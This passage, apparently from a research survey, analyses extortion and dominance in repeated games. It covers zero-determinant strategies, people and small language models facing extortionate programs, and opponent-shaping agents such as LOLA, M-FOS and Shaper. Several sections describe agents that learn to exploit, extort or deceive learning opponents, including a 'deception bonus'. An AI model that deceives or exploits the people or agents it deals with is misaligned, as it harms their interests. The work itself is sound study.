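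Mutual defection also hides extortion. Once Extort-2 and its opponent both defect, a longer match or a better estimate won't show what Extort-2 would have done after cooperation. Filling in these missing responses with a cooperation rate close to zero makes Extort-2 look like an agent that always defects.

The most serious problem with applying the method to learning agents is that it assumes a fixed strategy. Suppose an agent cooperates in the first 500 rounds and defects in the next 500, whatever its opponent does, while the opponent tosses coins. In the pooled record, the agent repeats its own last move in every round except the one in which it switches. If the opponent defected just before the switch, the estimate of p₂ is about 249/250 and the others are 1, 0 and 0. The method gives a factor of 16 with an error of almost zero, which looks like textbook extortion. If the opponent cooperated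 just before the switch instead, the factor is −1.

Splitting the record at the points where the agent learns would prevent this, but the resulting records would be shorter. Researchers could also check that the four changes in cooperation are well away from zero, because a small error is not evidence of a good fit when the changes themselves are close to zero.

Changing environments add to the number of probabilities. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) extends Press and Dyson's idea to games whose payoffs depend on a state that can change from round to round. In one example, a blue agent and a red agent can pick up a coin that alternates between the two colours. Taking any coin earns 1 point, but taking one of the other agent's colour makes that agent lose 2. When both take only their own colour, one earns 1 and the other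 earns nothing in each round, but they earn the same amount over the whole cycle. A researcher who looked only at blue rounds would find a large payoff gap between two perfectly cooperative agents.

McAvoy and colleagues prove a condition under which one agent can force a linear relation between long-run payoffs. They also train an "enforcer" that adjusts its strategy to bring the two agents' payoffs closer to a relation they choose. They mostly chose equal payoffs, which uses this kind of control for fairness rather than extortion. In a game with two levels of cooperation, no strategy could enforce one of the relations they tried, but the enforcer still learned to make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish opponent.

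When a game has more than one state, a strategy with a memory of one round can depend on the previous state, both players' previous moves and the current state. With two states, that means estimating up to 16 probabilities instead of four.

### Winning matches and losing tournaments

Knight and colleagues applied their method to a tournament of 204 strategies. A strategy wins a match if it outscores its opponent, and its rank depends on its average score over all matches.

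| Strategy | Rank | Score per round | Matches won | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| ZD-Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

ZD-Extort-2, the tournament's version of the strategy worked through above, won 85 per cent of its matches but came 200th. Its opponents mostly didn't give in, and two thirds of its rounds ended in mutual defection. Always defecting won even more matches, so a high win rate isn't specific to extortion.

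The top scorers didn't extort one another, but they behaved extortionately towards some of the weaker strategies. Knight and colleagues conclude that sophisticated strategies recognise their opponents and adapt. Part of their evidence is that the squared error of these strategies varied widely between opponents, with a long tail of low values.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because tit for tat shows a similar pattern. Tit for tat only copies its opponent's last move, and it has a true factor of 1 and no error, but in the tournament its median factor was 0.06 and its average error was 0.77. When it meets a cooperative opponent, both cooperate throughout, and the method fills in the three missing probabilities as if tit for tat always cooperated. A fixed strategy can therefore seem to change with its opponent. The win rates are better evidence, because tit for tat never outscored an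 opponent, while the top scorer beat nearly a quarter of its opponents and still cooperated with most of the others.

The ranking also depends on which strategies enter. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017, *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*) trained strategies of this kind against more than 170 opponents, many of them well known, which is good preparation for a tournament drawn from the same library. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

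### Why extortion doesn't take over

Extortion does poorly against itself, a problem that doesn't depend on the choice of entrants. Two agents that play Extort-2 both end up defecting and earn 1 each. In a population of only these agents, a newcomer that always cooperates earns 2.25, more than the residents, so its strategy spreads.

Cooperation doesn't spread through the whole population, because an extorting agent earns 3.5 from a cooperator, while cooperators earn only 3 from each other. A cooperator earns 2.25 against an extorting agent, and two extorting agents earn 1 each. If these are the only two strategies, the payoffs have the same ranking as in Chicken, with extorting as hawk and always cooperating as dove. The formula for Chicken's mixed equilibrium gives a population in which 2/7 of agents, or 29 per cent, extort.

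Conditional play can therefore sustain a one-sided relationship in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it makes yielding the best reply. But the relationship is fragile. An agent whose opponent always cooperates could earn 5 instead of 3.5 by defecting every round, though the relationship would end if the opponent responded.

Extortion does worse when the population contains more strategies. Knight and colleagues started a simulated population with equal shares of each strategy, leaving out those that exploit knowledge of the game's length, and let the shares grow or shrink according to payoff. Only strategies that had ranked highly by score survived, 39 of them with shares above 1 per cent. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) found that the strategies best at resisting newcomers used a "handshake", an opening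 sequence by which copies recognise each other. Extort-2 remembers only one round and has no such signal, so it can't treat copies of itself differently from other opponents.

### How people respond

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. Two of the program's four versions were extortionate, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They tied the players' scores together in a similar way, but the program bore most of any loss from falling short of full cooperation. Against all four versions, students would have earned most by cooperating in every round.

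The students didn't know this, or what they were playing against. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, they were told only that they would play many rounds against the same opponent. Each point was worth 10 euro cents.

The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as the theory predicts. But people cooperated with them in only 34.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 67.7 per cent for the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 playing generous programs.

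When people cooperated 10 percentage points less with the stronger extortioner, they lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9, or 2.6 times as much. The theory predicts a ratio of 3, the program's extortion factor. The higher this factor, therefore, the more a victim's refusal to cooperate costs the extortioner for each cent the victim gives up.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals mainly as a response to unfairness, and more than half of the participants said in a questionnaire that equality had influenced them. Another possibility is that 60 rounds were too few for participants to learn that cooperating would earn them more. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested both explanations with 256 students. They used the stronger program of each type, extortionate and generous, ran games of 60 or 500 rounds,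 and told only half of the students that their opponent was a computer.

The extortionate program outscored the generous one only when people played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. It averaged 2.94 points, against 2.26 for the generous program. People cooperated about equally with both, and their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. When people didn't know they were playing a computer, the generous program's lead was larger over 500 rounds than in shorter sessions.

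It isn't clear how knowing that the opponent was a machine affected people's play. People may care less about fairness when they play a machine. They may also assume that its strategy is fixed, so punishing it would be pointless. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a human opponent with a fixed strategy would have the same effect.

*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the two 500-round conditions with informed students, explains why learning takes so long. After mutual cooperation, the extortionate program cooperates with probability 0.692, so a person can expect 2.08 points in the next round from cooperating and 3.77 from defecting. Defecting looks better after every other outcome too. People benefit from cooperating only later, when the program responds to it.

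When people extort, their payoff depends on their position. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort in all their games but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who extorted to win a 10-euro bonus earned more than their partners but less than generous players until the bonus was added.

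*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports a clearer case of successful extortion. In its treatment with replacement of players, 13 of the 29 players in the stronger position extorted their partners. These extortioners averaged 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1, while the other 16 players in the stronger position averaged 22.1. Players were classified by their own behaviour, and the definition of extortion included cooperating less than one's partners. This builds in some payoff advantage over those partners, but it doesn't guarantee higher earnings than the other players in the stronger position.

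### How language models respond

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, gave the same four programs to five small open language models. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, choosing its moves from a written description of the game and the history so far. The researchers report two differences in cooperation rates:

Δ = (rate against generous programs) − (rate against extortionate programs)

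ρ = (rate after mutual cooperation) − (rate after cooperating while the program defected)

| Model | Reasoning model? | Δ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | yes | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled version) | yes | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | no | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | yes | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | no | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The students in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment had a Δ of 67.7 − 34.2 = 33.5 percentage points, or +0.34, almost the same as the DeepSeek model. The comparison is rough, because the students played twice as many rounds and didn't know when the game would end, while the models' prompt gave the exact number of rounds.

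Jung and colleagues say that models that produce a chain of reasoning before they answer (Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo) adapt more to their opponents. This describes the average of the three, and Olmo hardly distinguished between extortion and generosity. With three reasoning models and two others, the results are better read model by model.

A low Δ is also hard to interpret. The prompt told the models to maximise their total score, and the way to do that against any of these four programs is to cooperate until the final round. A model that worked this out would have a Δ and a ρ close to zero, as would one that cooperates out of habit or one that always defects. To tell these models apart, we need the cooperation rates as well as the differences between them. Jung and colleagues, however, treat a low Δ as a failure to respond, which they call "passive compliance" in a cooperative model. A high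 Δ means that the model either gave up points to resist extortion or didn't notice it was giving them up.

For Qwen3-8B, the second explanation has some support. In its written reasoning, the model estimated the chance p that the program would cooperate and compared 3p for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting. Defecting always scores higher in this one-round calculation, which may also have slowed the students down. When the researchers added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the best total, Δ rose from +0.53 to +0.80 because the model cooperated more steadily with the generous programs. Against extortion, its cooperation still collapsed, although continuing to cooperate would have earned it more.

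## Dominance over an opponent that learns

The programs in these extortion experiments had fixed strategies, and only their opponents could adapt. This gave the programs an advantage because a learning agent adjusts to whatever its opponent does, so an opponent that never changes determines what the agent learns.

Suppose that in the Chicken game with payoffs of 5, 0, −2 and −10, A always plays hawk, while B is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that starts with an estimate of 0 for both actions and always picks the action with the higher estimate. B tries hawk first, gets −10, and lowers its estimate for hawk to −1. It then plays dove for seven rounds, until its estimate for dove has dropped just below −1, and tries hawk again, which lowers that estimate to −1.9. After another 22 rounds of dove, it tries hawk a third time, and the estimate for hawk falls to −2.71. B gets −2 each time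 it plays dove against A, so its estimate for dove can't fall below −2, and it yields in every round from then on.

All this takes 32 rounds. A loses 30 points in the three fights and gains 145 from the 29 rounds in which B yields.

A benefits from playing hawk in every round only if B adapts. If B also played hawk in every round, each would lose 10 points a round, although either could cut its own loss to 2 by yielding.

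### Committing first

In 2001, Michael Littman and Peter Stone described two strategies for playing against learners, called Bully and Godfather. Bully works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, picks the action that gives it the highest payoff after that reply, and plays it every round. In Chicken, the best reply to hawk is dove, which gives Bully 5, and the best reply to dove is hawk, which gives Bully −2, so Bully always plays hawk. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to either action is to defect, so Bully defects and gets a payoff of only 1.

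Godfather relies on a threat. It looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, and plays its action in the pair as long as the opponent plays the other. If the opponent deviates, Godfather limits the opponent's payoff to what the opponent could have guaranteed itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means cooperating and punishing defection, much like tit for tat. In Chicken, each player can guarantee itself −2 by always yielding, and the only pair of actions that gives both more is for both to yield. Godfather therefore tries to get both players to yield, whereas Bully tries to make only the opponent yield. The threat works only on a learner that connects its current payoff with its earlier actions.

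Bully always plays a single action, but a player can also commit to a random mixture. The Stackelberg value is the highest expected payoff a player can get by committing to a strategy, mixed or not, when the opponent knows it and makes its best reply. In Chicken, suppose A commits to playing hawk with probability p. If p is above 5/13, B yields and A earns 5p, which is highest at p = 1. If p is below 5/13, B presses and A earns at most −2. The Stackelberg value is therefore 5, the same as Bully's payoff. Mixing does help in matching pennies, where one player wins a point if two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. A player who commits to heads loses every round, while one who commits to a coin toss earns 0 on average.

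*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang, 2025) studies opponents that reply to the average of a player's past actions. If the player repeats its Stackelberg strategy, that average soon matches the strategy, and the player earns about the Stackelberg value in each round.

But the player must know the opponent's payoffs to calculate this strategy. Otherwise it has to experiment, and a learner that responds to the player's average play reacts slowly. After 1,000 rounds of hawk in Chicken, A would have to play dove for more than 1,600 rounds before its share of hawk fell below 5/13 and B tried hawk. Earlier work showed that the number of rounds needed to get near the Stackelberg value can grow exponentially with the number of actions the learner has. The method of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues makes small changes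 to the player's average play until no further small change would help much. For a given accuracy, the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but the player may end up below the full Stackelberg value.

### How much of the gap did the agent capture?

The Stackelberg value offers a yardstick for dominance over a learner:

share of gap = (agent's payoff − equilibrium payoff) / (Stackelberg value − equilibrium payoff).

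In Chicken, the mixed equilibrium has a payoff of −0.77 and commitment has a payoff of 5, a gap of 5.77 points. An agent that takes turns with its opponent averages 1.5, which captures 39 per cent of the gap, while one that always yields captures −21 per cent. The always-hawk agent in the opening example captures 76 per cent over the first 32 rounds and 99 per cent over the first 1,000, because its losses from before B learns to yield are averaged over more rounds.

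The result depends on which equilibrium we use as the baseline. In the equilibrium where A presses and B yields, A already earns 5, so there is no gap left to capture. The mixed equilibrium is a better baseline because it is symmetric between the two players.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma stage game, there is no gap between the commitment and equilibrium payoffs, which are both 1. To gain from committing first, a player has to commit to a way of responding to the opponent's moves.

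### Doing better than commitment

An agent can sometimes earn more than the Stackelberg value by changing its behaviour once the learner has come to expect something. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, call the extra payoff the deception bonus. Their opponents are count-based learners, whose behaviour depends only on how often the agent has taken each action. Over T rounds,

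deception bonus = (total payoff from the best sequence of actions) − T × (Stackelberg value per round).

One of their examples is a version of matching pennies in which the agent wins when the coins differ. The learner also has a safe option, which gives the agent nothing and the learner a tiny reward. No fixed strategy earns the agent more than 0, but the agent can do better by alternating between tails and heads if the learner always chooses whatever would have done best so far. The learner then picks the coin that the agent has shown more often, or the safe option when the counts are equal. After the opening rounds, the agent wins every second round and averages half a point per round.

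Our Chicken game has no bonus, because 5 is already the highest payoff in the table. The Prisoner's Dilemma has none either, because a count-based learner defects whatever the counts are.

In games with random payoffs, Ahmadi and colleagues found a low average bonus when they drew the two players' payoffs independently and a much larger one when one player's gain was the other's loss. In both kinds of game, the bonus grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

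The bonus also depends on the opponent's learning rule, and some rules allow no bonus. A high score may therefore reflect a weak learning rule more than a skilful agent. Ahmadi and colleagues also prove that even approximating the best sequence is computationally intractable in general, so in large games we often can't tell how much of the bonus an agent missed.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

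A count-based learner ignores the order of events, so it can't detect that its opponent rewards cooperation. Learners with memory-one strategies can, which gives an agent more ways to influence them. In opponent shaping, an agent learns to steer the other agent's learning in its own favour. The usual target is a naive learner, which adjusts its strategy after each episode in the direction that would raise its payoff if its opponent's strategy stayed the same.

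Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts the opponent's next learning step and adjusts its own strategy to raise its payoff after that step.

In Chicken, let p and q be the probabilities that A and B play hawk. A's payoff is 5p − 2q − 13pq. At the mixed equilibrium, both probabilities are 5/13 and changing p has no immediate effect on A's payoff, so a naive learner leaves p unchanged. But B's next learning step changes q by α(5 − 13p), where α is B's learning rate. If A raises p by 0.01, B will lower q by 0.13α. A's payoff falls by 7 points per unit of q, so A gains 0.91α from B's step. LOLA takes this gain into account and raises p.

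LOLA usually looks only about one learning step ahead, and it requires a model of how its opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, which avoids both limits by treating the opponent's whole learning process as an outer game. Each move in the outer game is a full episode of the inner game, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent sees the strategies both players used in the last episode and chooses its own strategy for the next, while the opponent makes its usual learning step. The agent's reward is its payoff from the new episode.

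In these experiments, an outer game lasts 100 episodes, and training raises the agent's total payoff over all of them. The agent can therefore learn to give up points early if doing so lets it gain more from the opponent later. Each outer game starts with a new, untrained opponent, and over many outer games the agent learns how to influence what such an opponent learns.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Shaper, which maximises the same kind of total. M-FOS uses one network to choose a strategy and another to play it, while Shaper uses a single network whose memory carries over between episodes. The memory holds the opponent's recent moves and how its play has changed since the outer game began.

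### Payoffs against naive learners

In Lu and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. In their version of Chicken, a player who presses against one who yields gets 1, and the one who yields gets −1. If both yield, each gets 0, and if both press, they crash and each gets −100. Lu and colleagues also tested M-MAML, a method that learns only a good starting strategy and then continues as a naive learner. The table shows the average payoffs against a naive learner.

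| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma: agent | Prisoner's Dilemma: learner | Chicken: agent | Chicken: learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| M-MAML | −1.25 | −1.28 | 0.27 | −0.27 |
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In this Chicken game, the mixed equilibrium gives a payoff of −0.01 and commitment gives 1. M-FOS gains 97 per cent of the difference, LOLA 94 per cent and M-MAML 28 per cent. The two players' payoffs sum to zero unless they crash, when they sum to −200. The average payoffs of M-FOS and its learner sum to −0.06, so they crashed in about 0.03 per cent of rounds.

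For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the benchmark is the payoff an agent can get by committing to a way of responding. An opponent can always guarantee itself −2 by defecting, so no commitment can hold a well-adapted opponent below that. If the opponent always cooperates and the agent defects in half of the rounds, the opponent averages −2 and the agent averages −0.5, which is the most the agent can get through extortion. M-FOS's payoff covers 99 per cent of the gap between −2 and −0.5, and LOLA's covers 47 per cent.

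But the naive learner facing M-FOS earned −2.14, less than it would have earned by defecting in every round, which commitment alone can't explain. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner was cooperative enough, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and plain defection. Because the learner changed its strategy in small steps, it was always adapting to the strategy M-FOS had just stopped using.

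To remove this lag, they trained M-FOS against an opponent that saw M-FOS's next strategy and made the best reply to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, or 86 per cent of the gap, and the two players' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as in Press and Dyson's extortion. Nobody had programmed this strategy into the agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results in machine learning, reports that it surprised the researchers.

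Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with M-FOS and with Good Shepherd, a simpler method whose agents have no memory. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the naive learner's. Payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma are per round, and the others are per episode.

| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Coin Game | Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
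| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Another naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.47, 0.26 | 5.56, 5.56 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Shaper scored −0.1 and the learner scored −2.8. With the payoffs above, these are the scores we would get if the learner always cooperated and Shaper defected in 90 per cent of rounds. This result is 127 per cent of the gap. A share above 100 per cent in this game means that the learner did worse than it could have guaranteed itself, so it had not found its best reply.

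The last column shows quite different results. In this game, agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix they hold determines how they play when they meet. Shaper collected most of the tokens early on, especially the "defect" ones, which left the learner with "cooperate" tokens and let it learn that cooperation was rewarded. Both agents then scored about four times as much as two naive learners. The learners paired with M-FOS and Good Shepherd outscored the agents that were shaping them.

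### When shapers meet

An agent trained to dominate learners may do badly against another agent trained the same way. Two LOLA agents in Chicken averaged a payoff of −85.96 each, so they crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds. Each refused to yield, as if the other were a naive learner that would soon give way. The pair's payoff gap and rapport would both be close to zero.

When M-FOS played LOLA in Chicken, the agent that could commit first dominated. M-FOS averaged −0.94 and LOLA 0.87 when M-FOS had to begin with a random strategy, and LOLA usually committed to hawk after a single update. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its opening strategy, M-FOS averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

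In the Prisoner's Dilemma, shapers can end up cooperating instead. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents to maximise their payoffs over all of a naive learner's training. The agents learned to push naive learners into unfair cooperation, even when they started out always defecting.

To check whether this was extortion, the researchers fitted the agents' learned strategies to Press and Dyson's formula. With their payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, an extortionate strategy has cooperation probabilities of

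p₁ = 1 − φ(χ − 1), p₂ = 1 − φ(1 + 2χ), p₃ = φ(χ + 2), p₄ = 0,

where χ is the extortion factor and φ sets how strongly the strategy reacts. For example, χ = 3 and φ = 1/7 give (5/7, 0, 5/7, 0). Against an opponent that always cooperates, this strategy earns 1.29 a round and its opponent 0.43, a ratio of 3.

The researchers chose the χ and φ that minimised the sum of squared differences between these four probabilities and the learned ones. They took the learned probabilities directly from the agents, so outcomes that never occurred in play left no gaps. The formula fitted the 64 learned strategies well and 64 random strategies poorly. Tit for tat would also fit exactly, but the unequal payoffs rule it out here.

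When two of these agents trained against each other, they went from extorting to cooperating. Two such extortioners end up defecting, as two copies of Extort-2 do, and either would earn more by always cooperating. Each agent's strategy therefore gives the other a reason to cooperate more, just as it does for a naive learner, and as both respond, they move towards full cooperation.

This depended on the agents having met naive learners. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against one another, because they never saw how their behaviour changed an opponent over time. In a version with recurrent networks, three quarters of each agent's opponents were naive learners. The agents weren't told whom they were facing, but they extorted the naive learners and cooperated with one another. Whether such an agent appears to extort therefore depends on its opponent.

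A learner can also be better off with an agent that exploits it. Meulemans and colleagues used a game in which two players harvest apples, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can "zap" each other, which freezes the target for five steps. Naive learners paired with learning-aware agents did more of the cleaning and zapped less, yet earned more than learners paired with agents trained by other methods.

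### Leading, extorting or blocking the learner

A high score against a learner has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have led the learner to settle on its best reply to the agent's play, as in Chicken. The agent may have extorted the learner by rewarding cooperation while keeping most of the gains. Or it may have prevented the learner from learning anything.

In the Coin Game, two agents collect coins on a grid, with the same payoffs as in McAvoy and colleagues' coin example. Khan and colleagues found that experienced agents could collect every coin before a beginner reached any. The beginner then had no rewards to learn from, and the experienced agent could get a high score without shaping the beginner's learning.

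As a check, Khan and colleagues trained new naive learners against an experienced naive learner whose strategy was fixed. If a new learner learns nothing against this opponent either, the opponent's experience alone is enough to stop it from learning. They found that new learners learned better when each agent saw the grid from its own position.

The learner's learning curve is the easiest evidence to collect. If the agent leads or extorts the learner, the learner's payoff against that agent should rise as it learns to yield or cooperate. If the agent blocks the learner, the learner's payoff and measures of its skill, such as the number of coins it collects, should stay near their starting level. A payoff that rises and then falls below what the learner could guarantee itself suggests that the agent is exploiting the delay in the learner's learning, as M-FOS did.

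Swapping opponents gives stronger evidence. A learner that has merely adapted to a dominant agent should still play competently against others, while one whose learning was blocked will play like an untrained agent against everyone. Researchers can also keep the agent and replace the learner. Meulemans and colleagues did this with LOLA agents that looked 20 learning steps ahead. Two such agents earned little together in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which could have meant that they were just defecting. But when the researchers fixed one agent's strategy and trained a new naive learner against it, the agent extorted the learner, which showed that the low scores had come from two extortioners facing each other.

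An agent's score against naive learners is a poor guide to how it will do against other opponents. Khan and colleagues also paired their trained agents with one another in the Matrix game, without further training. Shaper scored 22.44 against naive learners, 28.61 against Good Shepherd, but only 7.32 against M-FOS. Two copies of Good Shepherd scored zero against each other.

An agent's score may depend on its opponent continuing to learn. Freezing the opponent, so that it keeps playing but stops updating its strategy, shows how much. Khan and colleagues tested an agent called Shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma and froze its opponents after two episodes. Shaper's payoff averaged −0.8 against frozen opponents and −0.1 against opponents that kept learning. It defected against frozen opponents that defected, and it exploited those that cooperated because it no longer had any reason to reward them.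 A version of Shaper without memory between episodes didn't adjust and averaged −1.25.

Freezing the learner so early mostly tests how the agent treats opponents that have learned little. To separate leading from extortion, researchers could freeze one learner that always yields and another that always presses. Bully would treat both the same way, while an extortioner would cooperate with the first and stop cooperating with the second.

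These tests would also be useful for language models. *MAGE* (2026) trains language-model agents to reflect on failed episodes and account for different kinds of opponent, from aggressive to conservative, in games such as a simplified form of poker. But an agent can recognise an opponent's style without changing it. To show that a language model shapes its opponents, researchers would need to pair it with opponents that learn, then compare its score with its score against frozen copies of them.

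## Turn-taking, monopoly and retaliation

Aggressiveness and rapport (the gap between two agents' aggressiveness) are averages over rounds, so shuffling the rounds would change neither, but the order of rounds can matter a great deal. For example, agents A and B could produce three different records over 100 rounds of Chicken with the payoffs used earlier. In the alternating record, one agent presses while the other yields, and they swap roles every round. In the block record, A presses and B yields for 50 rounds, and then they swap roles. In the coin-toss record, each agent tosses a coin in every round to choose between pressing and yielding.

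| | Alternating | Blocks | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's aggressiveness | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Rapport over 100 rounds | 0 | 0 | 0.06 on average |
| Average rapport in ten-round windows | 0 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Share of rounds that are fights | 0% | 0% | about 25% |
| Payoff per round | 1.5 | 1.5 | about −1.75 |

Alternation and blocks look identical over the whole record, even in the payoffs. We can tell them apart by cutting the record into ten-round windows and computing rapport in each. In the block record, one agent presses in all ten rounds of every window and the other in none, so rapport is always 1. The coin-tossers average 0.18 because two agents rarely press equally often in ten rounds. Only about 1% of their windows would pass the 0.55 threshold that Rachum and colleagues use for dominance.

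Rapport depends on the length of the window. If the agents swapped roles every five rounds, a ten-round window could contain five rounds of each agent's control and have a rapport of zero. Very short windows have the opposite problem, since a one-round window has a rapport of 1 even under strict alternation. Trying several even lengths is therefore safer. Keeping the sign of the difference, instead of taking its absolute value, also shows which agent was in control.

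### The Battle of the Exes

Hawkins and Goldstone (2016), in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, designed a game in which taking turns is an obvious solution. Two people who have broken up both want coffee at the same time, and their town has two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they choose different shops, the one at the better shop gets the higher payoff and the other gets the lower. If they choose the same shop, neither gets anything. Choosing the better shop is like pressing in Chicken, except that both yielding is as bad as both pressing, because they meet at the worse shop.

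In the experiment, 284 pairs of people recruited online played 50 or 60 rounds. The lower payoff was always 1 cent, and the higher one was 2 or 4 cents. In the "ballistic" version, players chose a shop once per round without seeing the other's choice. In the "dynamic" version, they steered figures across a screen and could change course at any time.

Three scores describe each pair:

efficiency = (what the pair earned) / (the most it could have earned)

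fairness = (high payoffs won by the player with fewer) / (high payoffs won by the player with more)

surprisal = average of −log(probability of each outcome, given the one before)

Low surprisal means that play is stable, because each round's outcome is easy to predict from the last.

In *Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with learning agents. Each agent used an actor-critic method to choose a destination based on the last round's outcome. In the dynamic version, each agent also had built-in reflexes that steered it towards rewards and away from the other agent. Each cell in the table gives the average for people, then for agents.

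| Version and payoffs | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, 1 and 2 | 0.70, 0.45 | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.61, 1.18 |
| Ballistic, 1 and 4 | 0.69, 0.46 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.62, 1.16 |
| Dynamic, 1 and 2 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.71, 1.17 |
| Dynamic, 1 and 4 | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.56, 1.09 |

The agents matched people's fairness, but players can score high on this measure by chance. Two players who chose shops by coin toss would have a fairness of about 0.75 over 60 rounds, higher than any value in the table. They would also avoid each other half of the time, for an efficiency of 0.5, which is slightly better than the agents managed in the ballistic version.

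An average fairness of 0.68 can also come from pairs that behave very differently. Freire and colleagues show one pair of agents that settled into taking turns and another in which one agent dominated. Both patterns have a surprisal of zero because they are perfectly predictable, but fairness is 1 for turn-taking and 0 for dominance.

Even together, the three scores would barely distinguish long blocks from strict alternation. If A got the better coffee for 50 rounds and B for the next 50, efficiency and fairness would both be 1. In the simplest version of the calculation, surprisal would be 0.07 bits, compared with zero for strict alternation. To tell the two patterns apart, we would have to look at the transitions. After A wins, B nearly always wins next under alternation, while A nearly always wins again in the blocks.

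Surprisal also depends on how we describe an outcome. In this experiment, the better payoff appeared at the top or bottom of the screen at random. If one player always goes to the top and the other to the bottom, they never collide and do equally well in the long run. This pattern is perfectly regular if we record where each player went, but looks random if we record who got the higher payoff. Hawkins and Goldstone computed surprisal both ways and kept the lower value for each pair of players.

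In the dynamic version, the researchers also measured how long players held out when both headed for the higher payoff, by recording how much of the round passed before one turned away. With the larger payoff difference, players held out longer at first but gave way sooner as pairs settled on a convention. That convention could be turn-taking or dominance by one player, so a fall in conflict doesn't show which one a pair adopted.

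Q-learning agents can learn to take turns in this game, but slowly. In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) report that the agents took more than 100,000 episodes to do so in the ballistic version, compared with about 25 rounds for people. Turn-taking appeared much sooner when the researchers reduced an agent's reward in proportion to how far it had fallen behind the other agent over the last two rounds.

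However, they identified turn-taking from fairness alone, and over thousands of rounds even agents that choose by coin toss have a fairness close to 1. They also set fairness to 1 when neither agent ever won the higher reward, so a pair that collided in every round would count as perfectly fair.

Language models have had trouble with turn-taking too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a related game in which two players must choose the same option but prefer different ones. It reports that GPT-4, now an old model, chose its preferred option in every round, whereas people typically learn to alternate.

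### The Honey-Jar Game

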